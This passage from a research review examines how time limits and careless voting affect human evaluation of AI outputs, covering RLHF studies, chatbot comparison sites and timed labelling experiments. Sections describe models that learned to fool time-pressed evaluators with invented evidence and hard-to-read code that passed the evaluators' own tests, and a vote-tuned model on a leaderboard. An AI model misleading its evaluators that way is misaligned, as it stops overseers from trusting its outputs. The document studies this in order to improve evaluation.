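| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Error rate, all outputs | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |

The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct, rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points, while the share of outputs that were correct barely changed. After training, the models gave more convincing evidence for wrong answers, some of it invented, and wrote wrong programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

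Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both the starting model and the trained one got wrong. This precaution is sensible because an improving model may stop making obvious mistakes first, leaving those that are harder to spot. The false positive rate would then rise even if the model had learned nothing about persuasion.

The precaution also makes the samples small. By design, about 100 of the 250 questions were ones that both models got wrong. With one judgment per output, the standard error on each change would be about seven points. The increases are much larger than that, but their exact sizes are uncertain. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the readers under the two reward models and for 90% of the programmers. With only ten programmers, the result for them is barely significant (p = 0.049).

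Perhaps the trained models simply made people readier to approve everything. The published figures are enough for a rough check. Let q be the share of outputs that are correct, T the share of correct outputs that evaluators approve, and F the share of wrong ones they approve. Then:

approval = qT + (1 − q)F

error = q(1 − T) + (1 − q)F

Subtracting error from approval gives q(2T − 1), so if q stays fixed, the change in T is (change in approval − change in error) / 2q. With q at about one half for the reading task, approval of correct answers rose by about two points under the general reward model and fell by almost ten under the task-specific one. For programs, approval and error rose by almost the same amount, so T hardly changed. General leniency can't explain these results, because people approved more of the wrong outputs without approving many more of the right ones.

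With the task-specific reward model, evaluators judged only 41.5% of outputs correctly. Because this is worse than chance, taking a majority vote could make the labels even less accurate.

### What the time limit could have contributed

With an untimed group judging the same outputs, the study could have calculated:

effect of the limit on the rise = (after − before, with the limit) − (after − before, without it)

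Wen and colleagues measured the increase only among evaluators with a time limit. If evaluators without one had also accepted 24 percentage points more of the wrong answers, the limit would not have caused any of the increase.

The limits were probably tight. Readers used their full three minutes for both models, unlike the debate judges who finished early with 90 seconds. In that time they could read about a fifth of a typical story, and they also had an argument to read. Even before the model was trained, they judged only 57% to 59% of its outputs correctly, roughly as well as Khan and colleagues' judges did from the question and answers alone. Programmers had 600 seconds per program and used an average of 540 before the model was trained and 558 after. They also wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs. So the extra mistakes don't come from people making less effort.

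More time would probably help readers with some of the tricks. An invented quotation is easy to expose by searching the story for it. A real quotation taken out of context takes longer to check, because the reader has to understand the surrounding scene. QuALITY's untimed readers did that kind of work and were right 91% of the time, although nobody was trying to persuade them of the wrong answer.

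The case is less clear for programs. In one of the paper's examples, a wrong program passed all four of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. If the evaluator's tests had been drawn at random from the official set, the chance of passing all four would have been 0.268⁴, or about 0.5%. Wen and colleagues picked the example to illustrate the problem, so it isn't typical, but it shows that the kind of test matters more than the number. An evaluator with an hour might write one test with very large inputs and catch the error, or write twenty more easy tests and become more confident in a broken program. These programmers may have written simple tests to save time, or because that is how they usually check code.

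Rushed training labels weren't necessary for the effect either. The task-specific reward model was trained on labels from people with no time limit, and the false positive rate rose about as much as with the Chatbot Arena votes. But those people never had access to the story, so their labels don't show what careful checking would produce.

A further experiment shows that the time limit on evaluators was not enough by itself to cause the increase in false positives. Wen and colleagues trained models directly on true correctness and had people judge the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the stand-ins. On the reading task, training did not reward the model for good explanations, and evaluators often chose "unsure". Programmers became more confident and better calibrated.

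Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two kinds of task, did not compare evaluators of different ability, and asked only whether an output was correct, when evaluators who gave more detailed feedback might be harder to fool. They suggest trying evaluators of different skill but do not propose varying the time limits, which they describe as "decent yet not redundant".

### A model that could not see the story

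The main challenge to these results concerns how the models were trained. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and found that the models in the reading experiments did not receive information they needed.

The reward models weren't given the story. They scored an argument from the question, the two options and the argument itself, so they could reward an answer for sounding right but couldn't check it. An appendix table lists these inputs, though it doesn't comment on the story's absence. Chandna and colleagues are therefore not quite right to complain that the paper doesn't mention the omission.

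Wen told the critics that judges in Khan and colleagues' debates couldn't read the story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help, including a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. Wen's team also defended withholding the story from the reward model as a way to simulate time pressure, since people with limited time can't check every answer against a long text. That defence is only partly convincing, because a hurried reader sees some of the story, and Wen's evaluators had the full text for three minutes. A reward model without the story represents an extreme case of haste, in which the rater never looks at the source.

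The model in training had a similar problem. The code cut each story off after roughly 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened stories with the full ones, it found that 86% to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. A model that knew the answer to the other 12% and guessed on the rest would be right about 56% of the time. The model started at about 52%, so it had little room to become more accurate and could raise its score mainly by becoming more persuasive. Wen's team replied that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. Even if that is true, the finding that correctness barely moved is much less surprising given that the model could seldom have found the answer.

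Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. With the original setup, the reward model's score rose and accuracy slipped, as in the original study. Their trained models also answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. Next they gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

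They conclude that the missing information fully explains the original pattern, but another of their runs contradicts this. When they put the cuts back and kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the original pattern did not return. So the change of model or prompts must have mattered too. They also tested for a rising score with falling accuracy, which is a stricter condition than Wen and colleagues' finding requires, because a model could mislead people more often even if its accuracy stayed flat.

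Most importantly, the replication had no human evaluators. It casts serious doubt on whether ordinary training would produce such misleading arguments, but not on the finding that people given three minutes were fooled more often by the arguments that Wen and colleagues' models wrote.

Criticism has weakened the programming result less. Chandna and colleagues found that the study's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and capped programs at 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They did not retrain the coding model without these limits, so the size of the limits' effect is unknown. Wen's team maintains that its results count as unintended deception, because it neither told the models to deceive people nor rewarded them for doing so.

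Neither side disputes that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead. Chandna and colleagues write that it clearly can, and that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after a model was trained for approval, more than 80% of its responses received the top rating, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language became more common on a test about selling products. This supports the link between approval and misleading language, but it isn't evidence about the effect of time limits.

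### Outputs that take longer to check

A model's solutions can also become hard to evaluate even when it isn't rewarded for persuasion. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model to solve school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model wrote longer solutions, working through each problem in several ways, and they eventually became nearly unintelligible, though the answers were often right.

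Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 people 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. As the model's training went on, people became less accurate and took longer to reach a correct verdict. OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on the most heavily trained solutions. The comparison was fairly careful, with almost 16,000 judgments, random assignment, and equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each training stage for each person. An earlier pilot with ten people showed the stages in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected its results.

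This looks like the opposite of what Wen and colleagues found when they trained on true correctness, probably because the models' outputs differed. Kirchner and colleagues' model rambled until people could no longer follow it in the time available, while Wen and colleagues' reading model gave weak explanations that left people unsure. Neither model was rewarded for explaining clearly, so its style could drift in either direction.

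The maths study is better evidence that time was part of the problem, because people needed longer as the solutions got worse, but the limit stayed at 45 seconds. A limit that is long enough at the start of training can be too short by the end. But Kirchner and colleagues had no untimed group either, and some of the late solutions might be hard to judge correctly even without a time limit.

They got better results by changing the reward. They trained a much smaller model to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and rewarded the larger model for correct solutions that the small one scored as likely to be correct. They also trained the larger model to write convincing wrong solutions, which they used to train the small one to detect errors better. Over successive rounds, people became faster and more accurate at checking the solutions meant to be correct. By the end, these solutions were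 as easy to check as at the start and were correct more often. However, a model trained only for correct answers still solved more problems.

Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, used human judgments made under a time limit in the training reward. Five volunteers judged each claim about an image within 20 seconds. Wrong claims that at least four volunteers caught counted as obvious. Wrong claims that at most two caught counted as elusive, as did those that three caught if the median response took over 12 seconds. Training penalized a wrong answer more if few volunteers had judged that item correctly. Compared with training on accuracy alone, this raised accuracy on the elusive items by 6 to 10 percentage points across three models. In a blinded test, people also found one retrained model's errors easier to catch than the original model's.

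The method relies on the 20-second limit to identify hard errors. Some errors are hard no matter how much time people have, such as a mistake about whether a boat in a photograph is made of wood. Others may only need a closer look, and the volunteers' scores don't show which kind an error is.

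## 2023–2026: casual voting on public chatbot comparison sites

Visitors to public chatbot comparison sites can take as long as they like over each comparison, but nobody pays them to read carefully or checks whether they do. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the best-known site, Chatbot Arena, in 2023. Its operators later renamed it LMArena and then Arena. By February 2026, Arena was reporting more than five million votes.

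A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two anonymous models, side by side. The visitor can vote for one of them, declare a tie, mark both as bad, or keep chatting until one seems better. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, call each comparison a battle and turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model:

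P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B)

Here β_A and β_B are the two models' ratings, fitted to all the votes at once, and σ is the logistic function also used in a reward model's loss. The site rescales the ratings so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The quality of the votes matters for training as well as rankings, because Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models on them.

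In the site's first months, answers averaged 269 tokens, so reading two of them would take about 100 seconds at an ordinary pace. Checking their facts would take longer. Visitors can use the models for free whether or not they read or check the answers.

Unlike most paid labelers, visitors wrote the prompt and know what they wanted from it, so someone who asks for a birthday poem can judge the result quickly and well. Visitors have a harder time judging answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves.

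### Graduate students check the votes

To test the votes, Chiang and colleagues drew random samples of 160 battles in which GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's strongest model, faced one of two weaker models. Berkeley graduate students judged the same answers without knowing which model wrote each. They were told to check facts carefully with tools such as a search engine, and took three to five minutes per battle.

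The table gives the agreement rates, with my rough correction for chance (κ) in brackets, based on how often each group chose GPT-4-Turbo.

| Who is compared | Against Llama-2-13B | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% (−0.07) | 73.8% (0.20) |
| Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% (0.18) | 83.1% (0.42) |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% (0.51) | 79.4% (0.16) |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality. They say experts agreed with each other 5 to 10 points more often than with voters, and they attribute most of this gap to voters making mistakes or missing factual errors. But the gap differs widely between the two samples. In the Llama-2-13B sample, the experts agreed with each other 12 to 17 points more often than with the voters, while in the GPT-3.5-Turbo sample, one expert agreed with the voters more often than with the other expert.

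The raw percentages are also high partly because the experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 82% to 89% of battles. A person who chose it every time would have matched the experts at least as often as most of the voters did. After correction for chance, voters' agreement with the experts ranges from none to moderate. The correction is approximate because ties complicate both the win rates and the agreement rates, and κ is unstable when one side nearly always wins.

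The votes matched the experts better on the overall result than on individual battles, and the overall result matters more for ranking models. Voters and experts all put GPT-4-Turbo well ahead of Llama-2-13B, but its lead was smaller among voters. It won 81% of battles by their votes, compared with 87% and 89% by the experts' judgments. On the rating scale, that is a lead of about 250 points instead of 330 to 370. Random carelessness would shrink a lead like this without reversing it. The check doesn't show what happens between two closely matched models, where a shared preference for longer or neater answers could decide the order.

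It also doesn't isolate the effect of time, because the experts had search engines and instructions to check facts, and they were judging other people's prompts. More time doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024), four computer science undergraduates rated answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, with unlimited time and the option to ask the researchers for clarification. Their chance-corrected agreement on qualities such as reasoning and organization still ranged only from −0.12 to 0.27.

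### Adjusting for length and formatting

If voters favour long, heavily formatted answers, the site can estimate how much and adjust the ratings. This is style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms to the rating formula for the difference between the two answers in length and in numbers of headers, bold passages and lists:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + … + γ₄z₄)

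Each z measures one difference in style, and each γ is the weight that best fits the votes. For length, z starts as the difference in tokens divided by the total:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The length difference is divided by the two answers' combined length, so the same 20 tokens count for more when the answers are short. A 40-token answer against a 20-token one gives 0.33, while 520 tokens against 500 gives only 0.02. The regression fits the ratings and the weights together. If a model wins only as often as its extra length would predict, the length term accounts for those wins and the model's rating doesn't rise.

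Length mattered most by far. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose.

The adjustment can remove too much, because longer answers, like longer summaries, may cover more, and the regression cannot separate extra coverage from padding. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say they hope to run randomized trials.

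The adjustment also can't supply a judgment that nobody made. If two answers have the same length and formatting, and one contains a false date that the voter didn't check, every z is zero and the adjustment does nothing. In the extreme case where all voters chose the longer answer, subtracting the effect of length would leave the models with roughly equal ratings, not a ranking by quality.

Evidence from compar:IA, a chatbot comparison site that the French government opened in 2024, suggests that these limits matter in practice. The site works much like Chatbot Arena and applies style control by default. On its live leaderboard in July 2026, switching style control on moved OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) tested whether such adjustments bring the site's rankings closer to scores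 on benchmarks that don't use votes. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, from 0.717 to 0.703 on the broadest one. All these differences could be due to chance, and the benchmark data didn't cover the two models that moved most. Still, the adjusted ranking hasn't been shown to measure ability better.

### The two-second claim

Surge AI, a company that sells data labelling, is the harshest critic of the votes. In an undated post, it says that LMArena's visitors skim for two seconds and then click their favourite. It also says that it examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since careful paid labelling is the obvious alternative to free votes.

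Surge's examples show real kinds of error. In one, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. A short calculation would have exposed the mistake, since the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular pan 117. But the example doesn't show how long the voter spent before choosing.

Surge's 52% disagreement rate is hard to interpret. If Surge counted only votes for one answer or the other, the voters did no better than chance by its standard, since random votes would disagree with it half the time and the difference between 50% and 52% is within sampling error for 500 votes. If it also counted ties and "both bad" votes, random votes would agree with it less often, and 48% agreement would be better than chance. Surge does not explain how it chose the votes or whether its reviewers knew which answer had won.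 Its result does not necessarily contradict the expert check by Chiang and colleagues, since careful people also disagree more when two models are closely matched.

The post contains no timing data to support the two-second figure, although the broader suspicion that many visitors skim could still be right. Two seconds is long enough to read about eight words at an ordinary pace, or to scan about 22. Nobody appears to have published the time between a finished answer and the vote, for this site or any other. The public Chatbot Arena log that Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* has a timestamp for each battle but no record of reading time. Arena does not seem to have replied to Surge.

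A log of the time between answer and vote would not necessarily show how long a visitor spent reading. Answers usually appear word by word, and visitors can read them as they arrive, so a vote two seconds after the last word might follow a minute of reading. If the gap is ten minutes, the visitor might have been away for much of it.

### Random votes and a tuned model

Zhao and colleagues estimated how much apathetic voters could distort Chatbot Arena's rankings. They took 55,000 of the site's votes on 64 models, treated them as correct, and replaced a share of them with random votes. When 10% of the votes were random, of the three models they followed, Llama-2-13b rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7b fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b stayed at 21st.

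These shifts probably come from having few votes per model, because random votes don't favour anyone. If a model truly wins 60% of its battles against another, making 10% of the votes random lowers that to:

0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.59

Its lead falls from about 70 rating points to 63. The three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the data, so chance could easily change their order relative to models with similar ratings. With more votes, the same share of random votes should do less harm. Zhao and colleagues also point out that nobody knows the true share of apathetic voters, so 10% is an assumption. The site's safeguards, such as bot detection and daily vote limits, are better at catching automated votes than careless human ones.

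Votes that all push in the same direction are more harmful. When Zhao and colleagues instead gave 10% of the votes to one chosen model, each of the three models tested this way rose at least four places. They were considering deliberate cheating, but a shortcut shared by honest voters would also push their votes in one direction.

In April 2025, Meta showed how much a developer could gain by targeting voters' preferences. It had entered a model called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" on LMArena. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this version was customized for human preference, according to a statement reproduced on Simon Willison's blog. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added Meta's public version, and changed its rules. The public version did significantly worse, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg,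 later said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could be near the top.

Surge describes the tuned model answering "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis. The episode is good evidence that style can win votes and that developers can exploit this. It is weaker evidence that voters rush, because some people may read a chatty, enthusiastic answer in full and still prefer it.

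### Bold text and varied vocabulary

Zilinskas and colleagues provide the most detailed recent measurements of what correlates with winning a vote. They analysed about 137,000 French-language votes on compar:IA in which the visitor chose a winner, covering 116 models. They measured only the text visible at the time of the vote and adjusted for which model had written it. Zilinskas works for compar:IA.

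In a regression that included formatting, length and language, an answer with more bold text had 11.0% higher odds of winning for each standard deviation of difference between the two answers. The increase was 8.3% for length, 6.8% for headers and 3.3% for emojis. These effects are modest. In an otherwise even contest, an 11% increase in the odds raises the chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%. The features also tend to occur together, so the regression can't separate their effects precisely. When only formatting was included, the increase in odds for bold text was 19.0%.

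Varied vocabulary had a larger and steadier association with votes than bold text did, at 16.8%. The researchers measured it as the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words, a measure that hardly depends on answer length. A visitor can see bold text without reading but would have to read at least some of an answer to notice its vocabulary, so this association counts against the idea that votes depend only on a glance. But specific, well-informed answers may also use more varied vocabulary, and voters may be responding to some other quality of those answers.

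The association with bold text fell from 15.8% when visitors voted after one exchange with the models to 3.1% when they voted after more than one, while the association with vocabulary fell only from 16.2% to 13.7%. People who spend longer with two models may rely less on visible formatting. But visitors choose whether to continue, and those who do may have a different kind of question or have received poor first answers. About 89% of votes came after a single exchange, though Zilinskas and colleagues caution that this doesn't imply shallow reading. They suggest randomly changing the formatting of identical text while recording how long visitors look at it and how they scroll.

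### Waiting for an answer and reading it

The time a visitor waits for an answer is different from the time spent reading it, though the two overlap when text appears gradually. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied waiting time on compar:IA, making use of unintended behavior in the site's software.

From March 2026, when someone entered a prompt that a model had answered recently, the site randomly either asked the model for a new answer, which appeared as the model wrote it, or replayed a stored one. The developers had meant replays to look like answers being written, but a fault shortened the built-in delays. The typical replay took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a new answer.

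Among answers to the same prompt, being a replay (a stored answer shown all at once) lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.4. Differences in the text don't explain this, because the 265 stored texts that received votes both ways won 57% of the time when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters were also more likely to call the same text superficial (by 12 points) or incorrect (by 7) when it was a replay.

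This is stronger evidence than the formatting regressions, because the delivery was random and the words could be held constant. It shows that something unrelated to content can swing a large share of votes, and that voters may then describe their choice as a judgment of substance. It doesn't show that voters failed to read the answers, since text that appears gradually may be easier to follow, or an instant answer may look like a stock reply. When a replay competed with a new answer, the replay was complete first, so voters had more time to read the answer that usually lost.

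The prompts were also unusual, because only those that several people entered in identical form, such as a request for the capital of France, were eligible. The ten most common made up 62% of the eligible answers. A person asking an original question might pay more attention to what the answer says.

The same researchers then looked at ordinary answers that took longer than usual to write. Slow answers tend to be long or to come from stronger models, so the researchers isolated the delay by using server congestion, which made a provider's models take longer to write answers of the same length on busy days. They found no clear effect on an answer's chance of winning, with an estimated change of between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the time. Each doubling did make visitors about 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask another question.

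Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) had found that answers with longer loading times got more votes on the company's comparison service, even after adjusting for length and formatting. Scale AI, which also sells labelling, suggested that people take a delay as a sign of deeper thought, but acknowledged that other differences between the answers could explain the result. Chen and colleagues' result is better evidence about the effect of waiting itself, because the delays in their study came from busy servers.

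The compar:IA times run from when the site requests an answer to when the last piece of text reaches its server, so they don't measure how long visitors spent reading. The typical visitor waited 26 seconds for the slower of two answers, and may have spent that time reading the faster one, watching text scroll by or looking at something else.

### Voters who reject more answers

If voters had become more careless, the better of two models should have won less often over time. The Chatbot Arena log allows a partial test, because voters compared some pairs of unchanged models for months. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes on such pairs, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, and found that voters became harder to please. The share of votes marking both answers as bad averaged 17.1% over the period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose among returning voters, and newcomers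 were also harsher from their first vote.

In 2024, when visitors chose a winner, they picked the higher-rated model about two thirds of the time, with no upward or downward trend. This is evidence against a growing share of random votes, but it doesn't rule out a stable habit of choosing by length or formatting. The ratings come from the votes, so a model that voters favoured for its style would get a higher rating and keep winning.

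Rejections could have risen because visitors were reading more closely and noticing more mistakes, or equally because they had seen better models elsewhere and expected more. Chen and colleagues can't separate these explanations, and the data end in August 2024.

### Arena's changes in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, visitors could keep voting within a session, with a new pair of models after each vote. One session in data that LMArena describes in *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reached 118 votes. Reading times could show whether people become quicker or less careful over such a run.

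In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles. Those votes have counted towards rankings since May. The *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that these battles tend to have longer and harder prompts, and that visitors can skip the vote. Arena also found that these voters favoured the answer on the left, so it added a term to the rating formula to correct for this. On compar:IA, by contrast, the left and right answers won almost equally often.

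If the site places the models at random, a preference for the left-hand answer can't reflect its quality. People interrupted in the middle of a task may be in a hurry and click the first answer so that they can continue, but the page layout could also cause the preference. Arena doesn't suggest hurry as an explanation or report how long the votes took. Its correction can remove the left side's average advantage, but it can't recover what hurried voters would have chosen after reading both answers.

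In June 2026, Arena launched a separate ranking for models that carry out longer tasks. It uses how people respond to the work, such as downloading a file or asking for another attempt, rather than votes alone. These signals don't require anyone to compare two answers, but people can download a file without checking it.

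## 2022–2026: recorded labelling times and whether slower raters do better

Comparison sites don't publish how long their voters spend reading, but several research teams have timed their own labellers. Using these records to check whether slow labels are more accurate than fast ones can give the wrong answer, because raters decide which comparisons deserve more time.

### How slow labels can look worse

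Suppose raters judge 100 easy pairs of outputs and 100 hard ones, and extra time improves their judgment of both. On easy pairs, quick judgments are right 90% of the time and slow ones 95%. On hard pairs, the figures are 55% and 70%. Raters who set their own pace take their time over 20 of the easy pairs and 80 of the hard ones. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Quick labels | Slow labels |
|---|---|---|
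| Easy pairs | 72 right of 80 | 19 right of 20 |
| Hard pairs | 11 right of 20 | 56 right of 80 |
| All pairs, raters choose the time | 83% | 75% |
| All pairs, time assigned at random | 72.5% | 82.5% |

The quick labels in this log are eight points more accurate than the slow ones, but only because most quick labels are for easy pairs. If a manager concluded that deliberation hurts and made everyone answer quickly, overall accuracy would fall from 79% to 72.5%. If the manager instead assigned the time at random, quick and slow labels would cover the same mix of pairs, and the comparison would show the true ten-point benefit of more time.

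Comparing quick and slow labels within each row also gives the right answer, but this requires knowing which pairs are hard. If the most skilled raters happen to be slow, differences between raters can mislead in the opposite direction, making extra time look more helpful than it is.

### Quick and careful image labelling

The same pattern appears in a real experiment on labelling pictures. In *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Quick and Careful Labeling Styles* (2022), Chang, Yang and Igarashi had 24 company employees sort images into ten categories. Twelve were told to answer as quickly as possible, with a five-second timer that displayed a reminder but did not cut them off. The other twelve had no timer and were told to take as long as they needed. Both groups labelled the same images.

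| Images | Quick, seconds each | Careful, seconds each | Quick, accuracy | Careful, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2.6 | 2.8 | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Clothing | 3.1 | 4.2 | 72.1% | 76.8% |
| Cursive Japanese letters | 3.4 | 6.1 | 58.1% | 60.1% |

Both groups spent longest on the letters and got the fewest of those right, but the slower group did at least as well as the faster one on every set.

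Chang and colleagues conclude that care helps on moderately difficult images, but not on easy or extremely difficult ones. This is plausible, since people recognise digits quickly and can't learn to read an unfamiliar letter by looking at it for longer. But the evidence is weak. The gain on clothing is barely statistically significant, and the 95% margin of error on the letters is about plus or minus six points, so care could have helped there by as much as eight points.

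The timer itself probably had little effect, since even the careful group averaged 4.2 seconds on clothing, less than the quick group's five-second limit. The groups also had different instructions and pay, with careful labellers earning one and a half times as much. Chang and colleagues don't state that they assigned people to the groups at random.

Careful labellers had a much larger lead in accuracy at the end of the task than at the start, even though they had sped up. On the first 50 clothing images, they spent 4.9 seconds per image against 3.1 for quick labellers, but were barely more accurate (73.7% against 73.2%). On the last 50, they spent 3.5 seconds against 3.0, and their accuracy was 80% against 71%. Perhaps the early effort taught them to tell a pullover from a T-shirt, and they could then do it quickly. If so, a fast label from a rater who started slowly may be more reliable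 than one from a rater who has always hurried.

Three simple image classifiers were also two to five points more accurate when trained on the careful clothing labels than on the quick ones. For digits and letters, there was almost no difference.

### Lawyers who chose in two minutes

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, timed preference labels on much longer material. Fifty-one practising lawyers judged AI-written legal work, such as memos, checklists and summaries of court filings, for 30 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the outputs under instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. On some tasks, a lawyer scored three outputs against a rubric, a list of criteria worth points. On others, the lawyer compared three outputs in pairs, choosing the better of each pair.

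Lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes to make a comparison and 4.73 minutes to give a rubric score. Yet they picked the output of higher intended quality in 66.9% of comparisons, while rubric scores put the two outputs in the right order only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Pooling all the lawyers' judgments on a task widened the difference. The rank correlation with the intended order then averaged 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics, where 1 is a perfect match. Individual comparisons were often wrong, but on most tasks more were right than wrong, so pooling cancelled out the errors.

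The two methods involved different questions, so this doesn't show that hurrying improves judgment. A rubric takes time because the lawyer has to check each criterion, and spending longer on criteria that rarely separate the outputs doesn't help. In about three quarters of cases, two outputs of different quality earned the same points on a criterion.

To see whether time mattered within a method, Yang and colleagues split the results at the median time. The faster comparisons matched the intended order 64.9% of the time, and the slower ones 70.8%. For rubrics, the figures were almost the same, 53.7% and 54.4%. The six-point gap for comparisons is consistent with careful reading improving accuracy, and hard pairs should, if anything, have narrowed it. But the gap may be due to chance, because each lawyer supplied many judgments and the margin of error could therefore be as large as nine points.

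Most of the lawyers probably skimmed. In the pair with the median length difference, the longer output had about 595 more words than the shorter. Reading those extra words alone would take two and a half minutes at Brysbaert's average pace for nonfiction, which is longer than the median comparison took. The lawyers could reuse some of their reading, since the same three outputs appeared in all three pairs. But three comparisons at the median pace leave time to read about 1,400 words, and the published length ratios suggest that a typical set of outputs had over 4,000. The instructions did not require this pace and only encouraged the lawyers to stay under 20 minutes per judgment.

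The gold label is also open to question because it records the level Claude was told to aim for, not the level its output was found to reach. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that the team used as a check, picked the higher level in only 67% to 69% of comparisons between adjacent levels. Lawyers with 20 or more years of experience matched the intended order in 55.7% of comparisons, against 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior lawyers may have read less closely, or they may have had good reasons to disagree with the intended order.

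### Longer answers and the lawyers' choices

Excellent outputs tended to be about twice as long as intermediate ones. The output of higher intended quality was longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so a rater could have scored 99.3% by always picking the longer output without reading either. The lawyers clearly didn't do this, but length could still have influenced them.

Yang and colleagues tested this by reversing which output was longer. They kept the excellent output in each pair and had Claude rewrite the weaker one to exceed it by about as many words as it had previously fallen short. If the excellent output had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the rewritten one had about 3,000. Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs. They chose the excellent output 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the change.

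To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, the team assumed that being longer helps an output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it:

before = 0.5 + Q + L

after = 0.5 + Q − L

L is the part associated with length, and Q is everything else. Solving for L gives (0.703 − 0.437)/2, or 13.3 percentage points. The original preference was 20.3 points above chance, so length accounts for about 66% of it. With only twelve lawyers, the 95% interval for that share is wide, from about 44% to 94%.

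As with summaries, preferring the longer output isn't necessarily a shortcut, because rewriting an output to three times its length may improve it. But lawyers were no more likely to choose the longer output when the difference in length was large than when it was small. They seem to have responded to which output was longer, which is easy to see at a glance, rather than to how much more it contained. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons may have been quick partly because lawyers relied on such cues.

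This also undermines the breakdown by time. In the original pairs, the longer output was almost always the better one. So the slower judgments may have scored 70.8% because those lawyers read more closely, or because they had a stronger preference for longer outputs. Splitting the 300 altered pairs by time would help separate the two explanations, but the published results split them only by quality level.

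### Quick choices and strong preferences

Psychology experiments also give a reason to expect fast labels to be accurate, since people tend to choose faster when they strongly prefer one option. If raters of AI outputs behave the same way, a quick label indicates that one output is clearly better.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tried to use this to train reward models. Their method ranks a rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster ones larger score gaps. Let s be the gap between the scores of the preferred and the rejected output. For one fast comparison and one slow one, the loss is:

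loss = −log( e^(s_fast) / (e^(s_fast) + e^(s_slow) + 1) × e^(s_slow) / (e^(s_slow) + 1) )

If the fast comparison has a gap of 2 and the slow one a gap of 1, the loss is 0.72. Swapping the gaps raises it to 1.53. With only one comparison to rank, the formula reduces to the usual loss for preference labels, −log σ(s).

In simulations where speed reflected the strength of a preference, the method matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the data. It did worse than ordinary training on real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared about 10,000 pairs of AI answers, with four people judging each pair. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, ordinary training scored 52.6%. Ranking the comparisons by speed scored 47.2%, no better than ranking them at random (47.7%). Ranking them by how strongly the four people agreed scored 55.6%, so the method works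 when the signal is good.

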